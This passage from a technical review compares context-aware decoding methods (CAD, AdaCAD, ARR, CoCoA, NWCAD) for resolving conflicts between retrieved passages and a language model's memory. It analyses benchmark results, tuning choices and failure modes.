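The prompt may explain part of the low scores under ordinary decoding. It instructed the models to answer using only the references, and the benchmark then counted them wrong for doing so. Someone who wanted a model to question its sources would word the prompt differently, and Jiang and colleagues did not test how many questions the models would answer correctly with a more neutral prompt.

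ARR recovered 354 exact answers out of 1,600, far more than ordinary decoding or the earlier contrastive methods, but only about a quarter of what the models produced without the passage. A fixed mixture weighted towards memory (τ = 0.25) kept more, 36.5 to 71.0 per cent depending on the model, but got at most 12 per cent of the correction cases right. On the instruction-tuned models, ARR scored 24.5 per cent with Llama 3 8B, 26.5 per cent with Mistral 7B and 11.0 per cent with Llama 2 13B, while ordinary decoding never exceeded 2.5 per cent.

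Jiang and colleagues claim in their abstract that ARR achieves this without sacrificing correction or agreement. On agreement cases, the claim holds to within a point for the base models. On correction cases, where the passage is right and memory is wrong, ARR gained 15.5 points with Llama 3 8B but lost 2 to 4 points with the other three base models. The losses were larger after instruction tuning, reaching 17.8 points with Llama 2 13B Chat. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this loss outweighed the gain in resistance. Qwen2.5 7B also dropped from 60.4 to 48.4 on Natural Questions, where the passages are correct.

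Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how many passages are false. The benchmark's average gives resistance cases, where the passage is false, a weight of one third, which is high for a reasonably well-kept document collection. For the base version of Mistral 7B, ARR gained 17.3 points on resistance cases and lost 3.3 on correction and 0.8 on agreement. If the true passages were split evenly between correction and agreement cases, the gains and losses would cancel out when about 10 per cent of all passages were false.

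### Why CoCoA did badly in the re-test

Khandelwal and colleagues had reported that CoCoA beat AdaCAD, but when Jiang and colleagues re-tested it, CoCoA's average score was 5 to 21 points below AdaCAD's, depending on the base model. On agreement cases, CoCoA scored only 30 to 32 per cent with three of the four base models.

One likely reason is that the released program is, by default, effectively CAD at α = 0.5. CoCoA and CAD at that strength score the same on all three parts of TriState-Bench with Llama 2 13B, and within two points of each other with Llama 3 8B. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because on correction cases CoCoA scored 55.5 with Mistral 7B and 26.5 with Qwen2.5 7B, while CAD at α = 0.5 scored 87.0 and 58.5.

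*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* identifies another default that could account for the difference. The released program blocks the end-of-text token until the answer reaches a minimum length of five, so the model cannot stop after a short answer such as "Paris". Removing the block raised Ministral 3 8B's score on restated passages from 22.2 to 63.2, but left Llama 3.1 8B's at 72.8. The re-test showed the same division between model families, with the Llama base models matching CAD and the other two falling far short. If Jiang and colleagues kept the default, the block probably caused much of the shortfall.

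The paper's CoCoA scores on distractors also need to be read with care. Removing the block supposedly raised Llama 3.1 8B's distractor score from 17.6 to 64.6, yet its scores on restated and helpful passages stayed the same to the hundredth of a point. For the 70B model, the main results give CoCoA 16.8, but a separate table lists 16.8 as the score with the block in place and 30.0 as the score without it.

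On the ordinary question sets, with the block removed, CoCoA scored 2 to 4 points below AdaCAD with Llama 3.1 8B and about the same as AdaCAD with Ministral 3 8B. The poor results in the re-test may therefore reflect the program's defaults more than the published method, but neither set of results reproduces the advantage that Khandelwal and colleagues reported.

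## How results depend on the strength of the contrast

Most of the losses reported for CAD on ordinary questions come from runs at α = 1. Wang and colleagues took that value from the original paper and acknowledge that it was tuned on NQ-Swap, where every passage contradicts the original answer. It is therefore probably too strong for passages that mostly agree with the model or only add detail.

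### Tuning CAD

Shi and colleagues varied the contrast strength α on three datasets. They found that a value of 0.5 improved on ordinary decoding on all three, and that higher values helped further where context and memory conflicted. But a model does well on all their tests by following the text it is given, so the results were unlikely to show much about how a strong contrast hurts performance on other tasks.

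Wang and colleagues later tuned CAD separately for each of five ordinary question sets. They chose α for Llama 3 8B using 500 training questions from each set, then scored the model on the test questions. The table compares the exact-match results with those of the untuned methods.

| Question set | Ordinary | CAD, α = 1 | CAD, tuned | Tuned α | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 0.25 | 45.5 |
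| TriviaQA | 85.7 | 40.2 | 79.6 | 0.25 | 82.5 |
| PopQA | 80.5 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 0.25 | 81.3 |
| HotpotQA | 51.4 | 39.5 | 46.8 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| TabMWP | 52.2 | 26.6 | 46.9 | 0.5 | 53.0 |
| Average | 62.9 | 43.3 | 59.2 | – | 62.6 |

Tuning CAD narrowed its gap with AdaCAD from 19 points to 3.4, and the smaller figure is a better estimate of what adaptation adds. However, ordinary decoding, which is equivalent to CAD with a strength of 0, beat tuned CAD on all five sets, so 0 would have been the best fixed strength for these questions. Ordinary decoding was also slightly ahead of AdaCAD on average.

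Tuning chose 0.5 for HotpotQA and TabMWP, which is odd because scores on the test questions were about five points higher without contrast. The search may not have included 0. Chance may also have contributed, since a score near 50 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

A method that beats CAD at α = 1 on such questions avoids the damage done by a strength chosen for NQ-Swap. It must also beat a modest fixed strength to show that adapting the strength helps, and ordinary decoding to show that contrast is worth using at all. Jiang and colleagues use CAD at α = 1 as their main baseline, but their appendix includes weaker settings. The next table gives exact match averaged over the correction, resistance and agreement cases of TriState-Bench.

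| Model | Ordinary | CAD, α = 0.25 | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.9 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.8 | 31.9 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 50.5 | 20.8 | 54.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.7 | 59.7 | 46.3 | 60.1 |

AdaCAD scores 14 to 34 points higher than CAD with α = 1. It beats CAD with α = 0.25 by less than half a point on two models and by four to five points on the other two. Ordinary decoding scores higher than both methods on every model.

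### From memory alone to double strength

The same appendix covers τ from 0, where the model answers from memory alone, to 2, which is CAD at α = 1. Each cell below gives exact match first on correction cases, where the passage is right, then on resistance cases, where memory is right.

| τ | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 / 91.5 | 0.0 / 71.8 | 0.0 / 74.3 | 0.0 / 94.3 |
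| 0.25 | 10.5 / 71.0 | 2.3 / 45.0 | 6.0 / 36.5 | 11.8 / 62.8 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 / 42.5 | 20.5 / 28.5 | 31.3 / 12.5 | 38.5 / 29.3 |
| 0.75 | 70.5 / 17.8 | 66.0 / 15.8 | 73.0 / 3.5 | 71.5 / 11.3 |
| 1 | 59.5 / 4.5 | 91.3 / 5.3 | 89.5 / 1.0 | 86.5 / 1.8 |
| 1.25 | 44.5 / 1.5 | 90.8 / 1.8 | 77.5 / 0.5 | 85.3 / 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 33.0 / 1.0 | 87.0 / 0.8 | 58.5 / 0.3 | 80.3 / 1.5 |
| 2 | 21.8 / 0.8 | 70.5 / 0.3 | 25.8 / 0.3 | 66.0 / 0.5 |

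Correction is highest with ordinary decoding for three of the models and at τ = 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. Raising τ above 1 doesn't improve it for any of the four, even though these are cases in which the model should follow the passage over its memory.

Jiang and colleagues describe a 15- to 20-fold fall in resistance between τ = 0.75 and 1.25 as a cliff. Their own figures show a 6- to 12-fold fall, and most of the correct answers are already lost by τ = 0.75. Llama 3 8B drops from 91.5 to 17.8 per cent by that point and loses only another 16 points by 1.25. The curve looks more like a steady loss, as more and more questions pass the threshold at which the model's preferred answer reverses.

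For Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B, a halfway mixture (τ = 0.5) does worse than either memory alone or ordinary decoding. Out of 100 correction and 100 resistance questions, Mistral 7B would get about 49 right with the halfway mixture, 72 from memory alone and 97 with ordinary decoding. At τ = 0.5, false passages have already overridden most of the right answers in memory, but most true passages have not yet overridden the wrong ones. This may be because the right names in correction cases are more obscure, so they start with lower probabilities and need a larger τ to become the most probable answer.

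The early peak for Llama 3 8B probably comes from the form of its answers. Mixing in some memory raised its correction score from 59.5 to 70.5, but the model gets only 2 per cent of those questions right from memory alone, so memory can hardly have supplied the missing names. It could have made the answers shorter, since this model seems to become wordy when given a passage, even a correct one that agrees with its memory. Shorter answers may also explain part of ARR's 15.5-point gain on this model's correction cases.

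The effect of a given contrast strength also varies by model. On agreement cases, a strength of 0.25 did not lower Mistral 7B's score and lowered Llama 2 13B's by less than 2 points, but it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 12.5 points and Llama 3 8B's by 23.

### Running on, stopping early and writing filler

Jiang and colleagues found that three of the models failed in different ways at τ = 2. Llama 3 8B kept writing after giving the answer. For the question of which country has the most pyramids, it produced "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids from the passage. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too soon, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral 7B produced rows of underscores, a copyright notice from a website, or only the word "Instructions:".

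The first two failures follow from the odds of continuing against stopping. Let r_c be those odds with the context and r₀ the odds without it. CAD changes them to

r_c × (r_c / r₀)^α

A stronger contrast lengthens the answer if the passage makes continuing more likely relative to stopping (the bracket is above 1), and shortens it if the passage makes continuing less likely relative to stopping (the bracket is below 1).

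Suppose that after "Sudan", the model without the passage assigns a probability of 0.90 to stopping and 0.10 to "has". With the passage, it assigns 0.60 to stopping and 0.40 to "has". (All the numbers in these examples are invented.) Ordinary greedy decoding stops, because stopping is still more likely even with the passage. But the passage has multiplied the odds of "has" over stopping by 6, so CAD at α = 1 favours "has" by 4 to 1, and any α above about 0.23 makes the model continue. Once it has written "Sudan has", it can copy the rest of a sentence from the passage.

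CAD can cause early stopping even against much longer odds. After "Greenland", the word "shark" might have a probability of 0.99 without the passage and 0.96 with it, while the probability of stopping rises from 0.0005 to 0.03. Ordinary decoding with the passage favours "shark" by 32 to 1. Without the passage, the odds were 1,980 to 1, so the passage cuts them by a factor of 62. CAD at α = 1 cuts them by the same factor again, which makes stopping the favourite by about 2 to 1. The rest of a name is prone to this error because it is nearly certain even without the passage, so the passage can hardly raise its probability.

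Jiang and colleagues explain Qwen's failure differently. They say that its memory strongly favours the stop token and that the negative exponent amplifies this. Their formula implies the reverse, because a negative exponent penalises whatever the model favours without the passage. A model that strongly favoured the stop token without the passage would therefore tend to keep generating under CAD. Early stopping requires the model to favour stopping more with the passage than without it.

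Mistral's filler comes from dividing by very small numbers. At α = 1, an answer whose probability rises from 0.80 to 0.90 scores 1.01 (0.90 squared, divided by 0.80), while an underscore whose probability rises from one in ten million to one in a thousand scores 10. At α = 0.5, the underscore would score only 0.1 and the answer 0.95. The underscore overtakes the answer at about α = 0.75. This would explain why Mistral's agreement score holds up well at first and then drops suddenly, from 83.8 at a strength of 0.25 and 73.3 at 0.5 to 47.0 at 0.75 and 25.0 at 1. The passage and its instruction may make the prompt look like a worksheet, where underscores and "Instructions:" would be natural, but the published outputs alone aren't enough to confirm that.

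### Would a plausibility constraint help?

A plausibility constraint would prevent some of these failures. The usual constraint excludes any token whose with-context probability is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. It would exclude the underscore, at 0.001 against a threshold of 0.09, and the premature stop after "Greenland", at 0.03 against a threshold of 0.096. But "has" would easily pass after "Sudan", because its probability is 0.40. The constraint should therefore prevent the collapse into filler and many of the truncations, but do little about answers that run on.

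The formulas for CAD and AdaCAD have no such cut-off. Neither does the one Jiang and colleagues use for their sweep, and Mistral's filler suggests that their program had none either. Some of the damage at α = 1 may therefore come from omitting a safeguard that Li and colleagues found essential in 2022.

A cut-off alone does not prevent contrast from lowering scores. The contrastive-decoding baseline of Yuan and colleagues had one, and its score on non-conflicting SQuAD questions still fell more than CAD's. The two methods also use different scoring rules, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the cut-off. Running CAD with and without a cut-off at the same α would isolate it.

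### Wrong length or wrong content?

F1 helps distinguish answers that are only the wrong length from answers that are wrong. An exact answer has an F1 of 1, so any F1 above the exact-match score comes from the inexact answers. The last column of the table gives the average F1 of those inexact answers. The figures are for agreement cases.

| Model | Exact match: ordinary → CAD, α = 1 | F1: ordinary → CAD, α = 1 | Average F1 of CAD's inexact answers |
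|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 → 21.3 | 73.9 → 37.9 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.8 → 25.0 | 87.8 → 27.5 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.0 → 36.3 | 90.8 → 56.2 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 93.8 → 72.5 | 95.8 → 80.4 | 0.29 |

Mistral's inexact answers are underscores and boilerplate that share almost no words with the right answers, so a more lenient scoring rule would still mark them wrong. Llama 3 8B's score of 0.21 is the F1 of a 17-word sentence that contains a two-word correct name, so most of its misses could contain the right answer. Qwen's average of 0.31 is harder to interpret. Answering "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark" scores 0.67, so truncated answers could make up just under half of its misses if the others shared no words with the right answer. These estimates are rough because wrong answers can also score above zero, for instance by sharing a first name with the right one.

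Grading replies by meaning shows more directly how much of the loss is a matter of form. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, where GPT-4o-mini marked the replies, CAD lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 14 points on restated passages. On the similar agreement cases of Jiang and colleagues, CAD lowered the exact-match score of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 36.5 points. The two tests are not equivalent, because they used different models, questions and prompts, and the first test's prompt explicitly asked for just the fact or name. If they were equivalent, more than half of the exact-match loss would come from the form of the replies.

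The experimental set-up can affect results as much as the choice of decoder. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, CAD at α = 1 lowered the score by 9 points in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by 17 in those by Jiang and colleagues. AdaCAD raised the score by 0.8 points in Wang's tests but lowered it by 3.3 in Jiang's.

In the second study, the answers from ordinary decoding that did not exactly match the reference had an average F1 of 0.23, so many of them probably contained at least part of the right answer. The researchers limited answers to 32 tokens and, as their discussion of Qwen indicates, compared only the first line with the reference. This scoring penalizes the contrast for every change in answer length, so a sweep that uses it may put the best strength lower than one that accepts any reply containing the right name.

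### The settings that adaptive methods keep

Wang and colleagues object that tuning α for each dataset is impractical, because real users send a mixture of questions and nobody knows in advance which ones involve a conflict. Adaptive methods are meant to avoid this problem, but they still have settings of their own.

| Method | Settings | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | A minimum strength of 0.3 for long texts | To match the highest divergences in question answering without conflict |
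| COIECD | λ = 0.25 and α = 1 | From a sweep on Natural Questions, which is also a test set |
| NWCAD | A divergence limit of 0.3, margins of 0.30 and 0.05, and the choice of contrastive method | The three thresholds from sweeps on the controlled test subsets |
| ARR | No numerical settings, but a choice of signals for direction and strength | By comparing candidates on the benchmarks it reports |

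AdaCAD comes closest to needing no settings for short answers, but the strength of its contrast still depends on the unit used for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Computing the divergence in nats (using natural logarithms) instead of bits would reduce the contrast by about 31 per cent at every token.

CoCoA has the most settings to tune, but its released code bypasses the three signals by default, so changing their weights would not affect the output.

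Yuan and colleagues tried a range of values for COIECD's two settings with the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, then used the chosen pair in all their other experiments. The results on SQuAD and StrategyQA are therefore a fairer test of the method than those on Natural Questions.

The choice of strength signal affected ARR's results. Jiang and colleagues compared three versions with Qwen2.5 7B. On the four ordinary question sets, the average was 40.1 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, 37.8 with a constant strength of 0.5 and 35.8 with a formula based on the KL divergence, compared with 41.5 for ordinary decoding. They adopted the first version because it improved results on TriState-Bench and lost the least on the ordinary sets. The published figures for Qwen therefore come from a method chosen using results from that model, although choosing among three versions leaves little room for overfitting.

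The selection problem is more serious for NWCAD, because its thresholds come from the controlled test subsets, with no separate development set. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* also reports results with the same thresholds for two other models and for the full question sets, which is a better test. One threshold, the no-context margin, may not be at its best value. The researchers tried six values from 0 to 0.30, and the scores improved all the way up to 0.30.

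The thresholds also depend on the mix of passages in the tuning data. Two of the three controlled subsets reward leaving the model's answer unchanged, so the overall score gives twice as much weight to preserving answers as to correcting them. A higher divergence limit preserves more answers and corrects fewer, so tuning on mostly useful passages would favour a lower limit. Anyone deploying NWCAD has to estimate that mix, as they would to choose α for CAD.

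## Whether a model's probabilities can show which source is right

A model's probabilities generally can't show whether a passage is right, so we still have to estimate that mix. As the Argentina and Paris examples showed, a true page and a false one can change the probabilities in exactly the same way. A decoder that uses only the sizes of the probabilities, not the words they belong to, must then get one of the two questions wrong.

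Looking at the words as well would not solve the problem. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) describes a prompt stating that Spain defeated Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. A model whose training data ends before the final has learned that Argentina are the champions. It computes the same probabilities whether the sentence comes from a match report or from somebody who invented it a year earlier.

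A rule can therefore succeed only on average. Suppose that, among all the questions that produce a particular pair of distributions, the context is right for a share r and memory is right for the rest. The best rule based on the two distributions always chooses the source that is right more often, so its accuracy on these questions is the larger of r and 1 − r. If r is close to one half for every pair, even the best rule does little better than guessing. The probabilities help if the context is usually right when the model is confident after reading it, and memory is usually right when the model is confident without the context.

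### Comparing the signals

Jiang and colleagues tested how well four signals tell correction cases, where the passage is right, from resistance cases, where memory is right:

- the most likely token changes when the model reads the passage
- the Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds 0.5
- the passage lowers the entropy
- the passage raises the highest probability

The first signal was barely more accurate than guessing, unsurprisingly, since the top token should change in both kinds of case. The two confidence signals clearly outperformed the divergence, and ARR uses the last one.

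The advantage of the confidence signals is an empirical finding about the questions in TriState-Bench. Jiang and colleagues argue that it follows from their theory, because correction and resistance differ in this asymmetry. But the theory only describes which answer is more probable in each distribution. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" turns one case into the other, and nothing in the formulas makes the distribution that favors the right answer more confident.

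The benchmark also makes it easier for confidence to show which source is right, because it leaves out facts that a model got right only some of the time. In resistance cases, the model therefore remembers the answer firmly, while in correction cases it may be guessing, which tends to spread its probability over many answers. Confidence would probably be least informative for the omitted facts.

Pham Van and Tran looked more closely at the divergence. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each question fixed and changes the facts supplied with it, which come from a database. With Llama 3.1 8B and a wrong context, AdaCAD's contrast strength at the first answer token averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it did not. The divergence thus gave no sign of whether the memory was worth keeping. (A decoder must also recognise cases where the context is right and memory is wrong, which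 this comparison leaves out.)

The strength was weakly related to whether the context was right. For the same question, it was 0.069 higher on average with the wrong context than with the right one. AdaCAD uses this difference in the wrong direction, because it amplifies the context more when the divergence is higher. On 267 wrong contexts for questions that Llama could answer alone, a plain reader without contrast gave a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, CAD 48 per cent and AdaCAD 70 per cent. All three were right 11 to 13 per cent of the time, so contrast mostly replaced abstentions with errors. AdaCAD's prompt ends in "Answer:", which may also have discouraged abstaining.

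### Do confident memories resist false text?

*ClashEval* (2024), a benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou, measures which source a model follows when only one is right. The table gives percentages for five models of that time. The last column averages the two columns of right choices, which gives the overall rate of right choices if each source is right half the time.

| Model | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: followed the context | Context right: followed it | Right on average |
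|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 53.9 |

On an even mix of conflicts, always following the same source would average 50 per cent, so all five models did somewhat better than that. According to Pham Van and Tran, ClashEval also found that models followed the context more when their own prior was weak, which is the pattern a confidence rule depends on. But if the context were right in more than about 86 per cent of these conflicts, always following it would beat Claude Opus's own choices. For GPT-4o, the threshold is about 77 per cent.

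A model's resistance to contradicting text helps only if the model resists more often when its memory is right. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found this pattern clearly in one of five newer models, Llama 4 Maverick. After a reminder of its earlier answer, Llama followed a contradicting statement 57 per cent of the time when that answer was right and 83 per cent when it was wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the gap was less than 5 points and not statistically significant. When these four saw only the false statement and the question, they followed the statement at least 94 per cent of the time, even on the best-known facts. Their probabilities might still have differed between right and wrong memories, but the study recorded only their answers.

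The link between a fact's popularity and how strongly a model remembers it also varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of the 31 models they tested relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3 14B and 32B did not. Larger models may remember even rare facts strongly, or the frequency estimate may not match Qwen3's training data.

### Calibration after reading a passage

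A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

Before a model reads any retrieved text, its confidence is a usable guide to what it knows. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses probability-based confidence to decide when to search for a document, and finds it useful even without extra training for calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B Instruct answered 54.2 per cent of questions correctly from memory and 72.7 per cent with retrieved text, so searching helped when memory was weak.

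A model's confidence is less reliable when it is given a passage. In *CalibraRL* (2026), accuracy still tended to rise with confidence, but the calibration error was 0.318, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. *NOVA* (2026) asked four models to state their confidence in words or numbers and found average errors above 0.4 with retrieved passages. Stated confidence differs from token probability, so the *NOVA* result applies only indirectly to decoders.

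A decoder could still choose between sources by comparing a poorly calibrated model's confidence with and without the passage, if the model were equally overconfident in both cases. The more serious problem is that false text raises confidence. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), which used only questions that the models could already answer, misleading passages overrode correct knowledge and inflated the models' confidence, even when only part of the retrieved text was false. ARR moves towards the context when the highest probability rises, so if token probabilities behave the same way, a false passage pushes it towards the wrong source.

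Measuring uncertainty differently may not help. *Three Regimes* cites earlier work in which semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary, had a correlation of 0.003 with resistance to context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which describes experiments with the same kind of measure, calls for new measures of conflict within a model's memory and better indicators of successful context use.

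### How much of the work contrast does

If choosing the right source matters most, a method that both chooses a source and applies contrast should do about as well without the contrast. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (NWCAD) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions of each kind. The "choice only" version of NWCAD uses ordinary decoding wherever the full method would use contrast.

| Passages | No passage | Ordinary decoding | Choice only | Full NWCAD |
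|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated answers | 48 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| Distractors | 50 | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| Helpful | 8 | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| NQ-Swap | – | 52 | 52 | 51 |

Removing the contrast from NWCAD changed no score by more than a point. NWCAD used contrast for only 1 to 2 per cent of tokens, but 5 to 11 per cent of answers contained at least one such token.

The paper concludes that decoding with context mostly requires choosing a source and rarely requires mixing them. The ablation supports this for NWCAD, but NWCAD uses contrast only when the with-context distribution is nearly tied, so the ablation cannot show how contrast would affect other tokens. The better evidence against applying contrast at every token is that CAD and AdaCAD seldom beat standard decoding on ordinary questions.

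The choice made little difference here either. Averaged over the four rows, ordinary decoding scored 57.0 and the choice-only version 57.5, a difference that could easily be chance with 400 questions. Answering from memory whenever the passage was a distractor, and using ordinary decoding otherwise, would have averaged 62.3. NWCAD's gate captured little of that gain. In the paper's routing figures, it took 74 per cent of tokens from memory on distractors and 63 per cent on helpful passages, where memory was nearly always wrong. The gate separated the two situations only weakly, even though many of those tokens would have been the same from either source.

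### Outdated memories and fluent falsehoods

Confidence will mislead a decoder when a firm memory is out of date. Years of text that was true when written can make a model very sure of a fact that has since changed, so a model asked about a recently replaced head of government may be both certain and wrong. If a new document leaves the model undecided, ARR and NWCAD both favour the old answer, as in the Argentina example. TriState-Bench hardly seems to test this. One of its correction questions is who determined that stars consist mainly of hydrogen and helium. The answer has not changed since 1925, so a model that gets it wrong probably never learned it well.

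A well-written false passage can cause the opposite failure. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim but gave no better evidence for it. The passage made the false answer more probable in all 31 models, with a median increase of 0.19.

Changes with no bearing on the truth also had large effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia 2.8B. In other model families, the same filler often lowered that share. Simply rewording the question could change a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. A threshold that works for one prompt may therefore fail for another.

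Models do respond to plausibility. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. It gave its original answer 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7 per cent when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible passages came from existing datasets in which questions have more than one acceptable answer, so following them was not always a mistake. Still, a false passage written to deceive would be plausible too, and the model was least able to ignore plausible contradictions.

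### Information from outside the model

An instruction about which source to use can have a much larger effect than changing the decoder. In *Three Regimes*, all five models followed a false document every time they were told to use only that document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed it less often: GPT-5.5 6 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick 51 per cent and DeepSeek V3 71 per cent. Every document was false, so the test does not show whether the models would also have rejected true ones.

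Pham Van and Tran's system instead takes the share of contexts that are right as an input. Given the true share, it beat the best baseline at every mixture of right and wrong contexts in GRACE, by up to 26 points. Its overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 45.3 with Qwen3.5 35B and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best baselines. On ClashEval, it beat CK-PLUG by 12 points.

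Some of the improvement comes from having the model write down what it knows before it answers. When the context was wrong but the model could answer the question alone, Qwen was right 8 per cent of the time without these notes and 67 per cent with them. Llama improved from 12 to 32 per cent. The models had the knowledge, but their usual predictions with the context rarely reflected it. The gains disappeared where the model lacked the knowledge, and a real deployment would have to estimate the share that the experiment supplied.

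Information about each source would be more precise than one share for all of them. *ConflictRAG* (2026) scores the credibility of sources when they conflict, and reports a 7.1 per cent improvement over hand-written rules. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) uses ratings of news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The paper acknowledges that these ratings may be biased and that an outlet's reliability can vary by topic and over time.

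Agreement between passages is also informative if they are independent. Models respond to the number of passages. *Three Regimes* cites a 2022 study by Chen, Zhang and Choi in which models gave a memorised answer less than 3.6 per cent of the time when given 50 to 100 passages. Many copies of one false page could presumably have the same effect.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses ratings of source reliability earlier, when choosing which passages to retrieve. Its test was too small to measure statistical significance, and some searches gave worse results with the ratings than without them. It also did not test false passages labeled as coming from a reliable source, which is the label someone planting a false passage would use.
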